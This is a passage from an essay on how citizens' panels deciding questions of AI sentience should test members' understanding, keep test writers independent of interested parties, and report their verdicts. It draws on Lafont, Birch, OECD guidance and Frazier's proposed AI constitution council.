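Cristina Lafont objects to expecting the public to defer to a panel's decision, because even if the panel scores full marks, the people outside it have learned nothing. In her example, as Birch describes it, a panel studies a radical law requiring everyone to be vegan and becomes convinced that it is needed, but the wider public remains unconvinced. If the government imposes the law, it forces people to obey a decision whose reasons they neither understand nor accept. If it holds a referendum instead, people will vote for what they already believe, whatever the panel concluded.

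Lafont also argues that voters need not follow the panel, since its majority may have been narrow. On the invented panel, 63 members opposed the protection after the same briefing as everyone else. A citizen who agrees with them has no duty to vote against her own view just because 87 strangers disagreed.

Birch finds this powerful but thinks much of its force comes from the example, compulsory veganism, which is far from anything most people accept. His panels start from the agreed principle that society should take proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering to sentience candidates, and they decide only which steps are proportionate. The questions are too complex for routine referendums, and elected politicians have too little incentive to give them sustained attention. He therefore argues that representatives have good reason to defer to a panel if its recommendations are compatible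 with their core policies. If a panel recommended a moratorium on AI but the government had won an election promising to invest in AI, Birch would hold a referendum as a last resort.

This answer works better for animals than for AI. The agreement it starts from is weaker for AI, because many people think machines could never be conscious and others want to be about two-thirds sure before granting any moral consideration. Someone who holds either view may accept that society should avoid causing suffering to sentience candidates and still think experts should not have put a chatbot in that category.

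Comprehension scores cannot remove the objection that a briefed panel no longer represents the public. High scores may even strengthen it, since members who have learned a great deal differ more from the people they are supposed to represent. But good scores do give outsiders a reason to take the verdict seriously, because they are evidence that the members understood the briefing. To accept the verdict for themselves, people also need the members' reasons in plain language, including those of the minority.

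### Would legislators or experts pass?

If officials discount a verdict because the panel scored 60 per cent, someone else will make the decision, usually someone who has taken no test. In a survey that the Royal Statistical Society published in 2022, only about half of roughly 100 British members of parliament knew that the chance of two heads in two coin tosses is 25 per cent, which is a much easier problem than combining three theories of consciousness into one credence.

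Experts would have gaps in their knowledge too. A neuroscientist may know little about how a language model produces text, an engineer may never have heard of recurrent processing theory, and a committed supporter of one theory may describe rival theories badly. Specialists already try out the quiz before the panel meets, and the organisers should publish the specialists' scores as a benchmark. They could also invite members of the parliamentary committee that will receive the verdict to take the same quiz, anonymously and under the same supervision.

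Panels should not be held to a standard of understanding that the eventual decision-makers could not meet. If the panel scores 60 per cent and the committee 45, rejecting the panel's verdict because its members understood too little would leave the decision with people who understand less. Legislators might object that voters can remove them, while nobody can remove a panelist, so panelists need to prove their competence in another way. That is a fair reason to test panels, but it does not justify such a standard.

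### Who writes and checks the test

Almost everyone with the knowledge to write a test on AI sentience has some stake in the result. A developer could face costly restrictions if a panel voted for protections, or might welcome customers who believe its chatbot has feelings. Campaigners for AI welfare want protections, while other campaigners fear these would distract from human or animal suffering.

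A developer or a campaigner could bias the test without including anything false. The developer could fill it with questions about how chatbots imitate human writing, and the campaigner with questions about scientists who take machine consciousness seriously. The answer key would be accurate, but the scores would mainly measure how much attention panel members had paid to one side.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a panel that would face this problem. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. Members would first receive a three-month briefing. AI experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body,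 would probably help vet them. Three months is generous, and the council's subject is not sentience. But industry experts would be teaching the people who judge industry's proposals, so they should not also write the test of what those people understood.

The remedy is to keep the briefers, the test writers and the auditors apart. The OECD regards evaluators as independent if they have no conflict of interest on the policy issue, take no part in designing or running the process, and do not answer to those who do. It also asks the people who prepare the evidence to declare their interests. Funding can pass through an independent public body. In Ireland, the prime minister's department paid for the research that evaluated the Citizens' Assembly, but the Irish Research Council ran the process of awarding it. This separation matters because a government that has staked its economic policy on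 AI is also an interested party.

O'Flynn and Sood call the way organisers construct briefing materials "woefully opaque". They want to know where the information came from, which groups the organisers consulted, and whether any group had a veto. Readers should be able to ask the same about the test. Organisers could publish the list of test topics in advance, though not the questions, and let outside groups propose additions. Birch suggests something similar for policy options. He noticed that Climate Assembly UK received a list of moderate proposals that left out a radical Green Party plan, and he proposes letting interested groups force a panel to consider additional options as long as they are feasible.

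Auditors should see the individual answers so they can look for questions that supporters and opponents of protections answer differently even when they score the same on the rest of the test. Examiners call this differential item functioning. Checking for it often reveals slanted questions that everyone on the drafting team thought were neutral.

### What official guidance asks for

The OECD guidelines recommend independent evaluation, especially for processes that last four days or more, but it is rare. In the OECD's 2020 survey, 67 per cent of processes relied on members' own reports, 17 per cent had an academic analysis and 7 per cent had an independent evaluation.

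The guidelines' criterion for comprehension is "perceived knowledge gains by members". In the model questionnaire, members rate from 0 to 10 how much clearer their understanding became and how well informed they feel, and report whether they found the evidence hard to follow. A note adds the option of asking a few factual questions at the beginning and end. A panel could therefore follow the guidance without testing members' factual knowledge. The criteria also set no minimum level of understanding and don't explain what to do with a verdict from members who were confused.

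Other parts of the guidance are more useful for a panel on AI sentience. Commissioners should plan and fund the evaluation while designing the process, and organisers should reserve time for it in the programme. The evaluation report should be public and open to peer review. Where individual answers would compromise confidentiality, the evidence should appear only as totals and averages. This is a real risk on a panel of 150 if readers know each member's age, sex, education and town. Researchers who want to repeat the sensitivity check may need supervised access to the data.

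### A reporting checklist

A report on a panel's verdict should give:

- the question put to the members, what they needed to understand to answer it, and the date on which the commissioning body fixed the comprehension threshold
- who wrote, approved, audited and paid for the test, with their interests
- how many members took each test, how many dropped out, and whether anyone supervised them
- the score on each essential point before and after the briefing, with the control group's scores and any benchmark from specialists or legislators
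- what the organisers taught again, and the results on new questions afterwards
- the vote of the whole panel, followed by the votes of higher- and lower-scoring members, with margins of error and a comparison of their education and first opinions
- the reasons of the majority and the minority, in the members' own words
- the complete questions and answer key, once no later panel will need them
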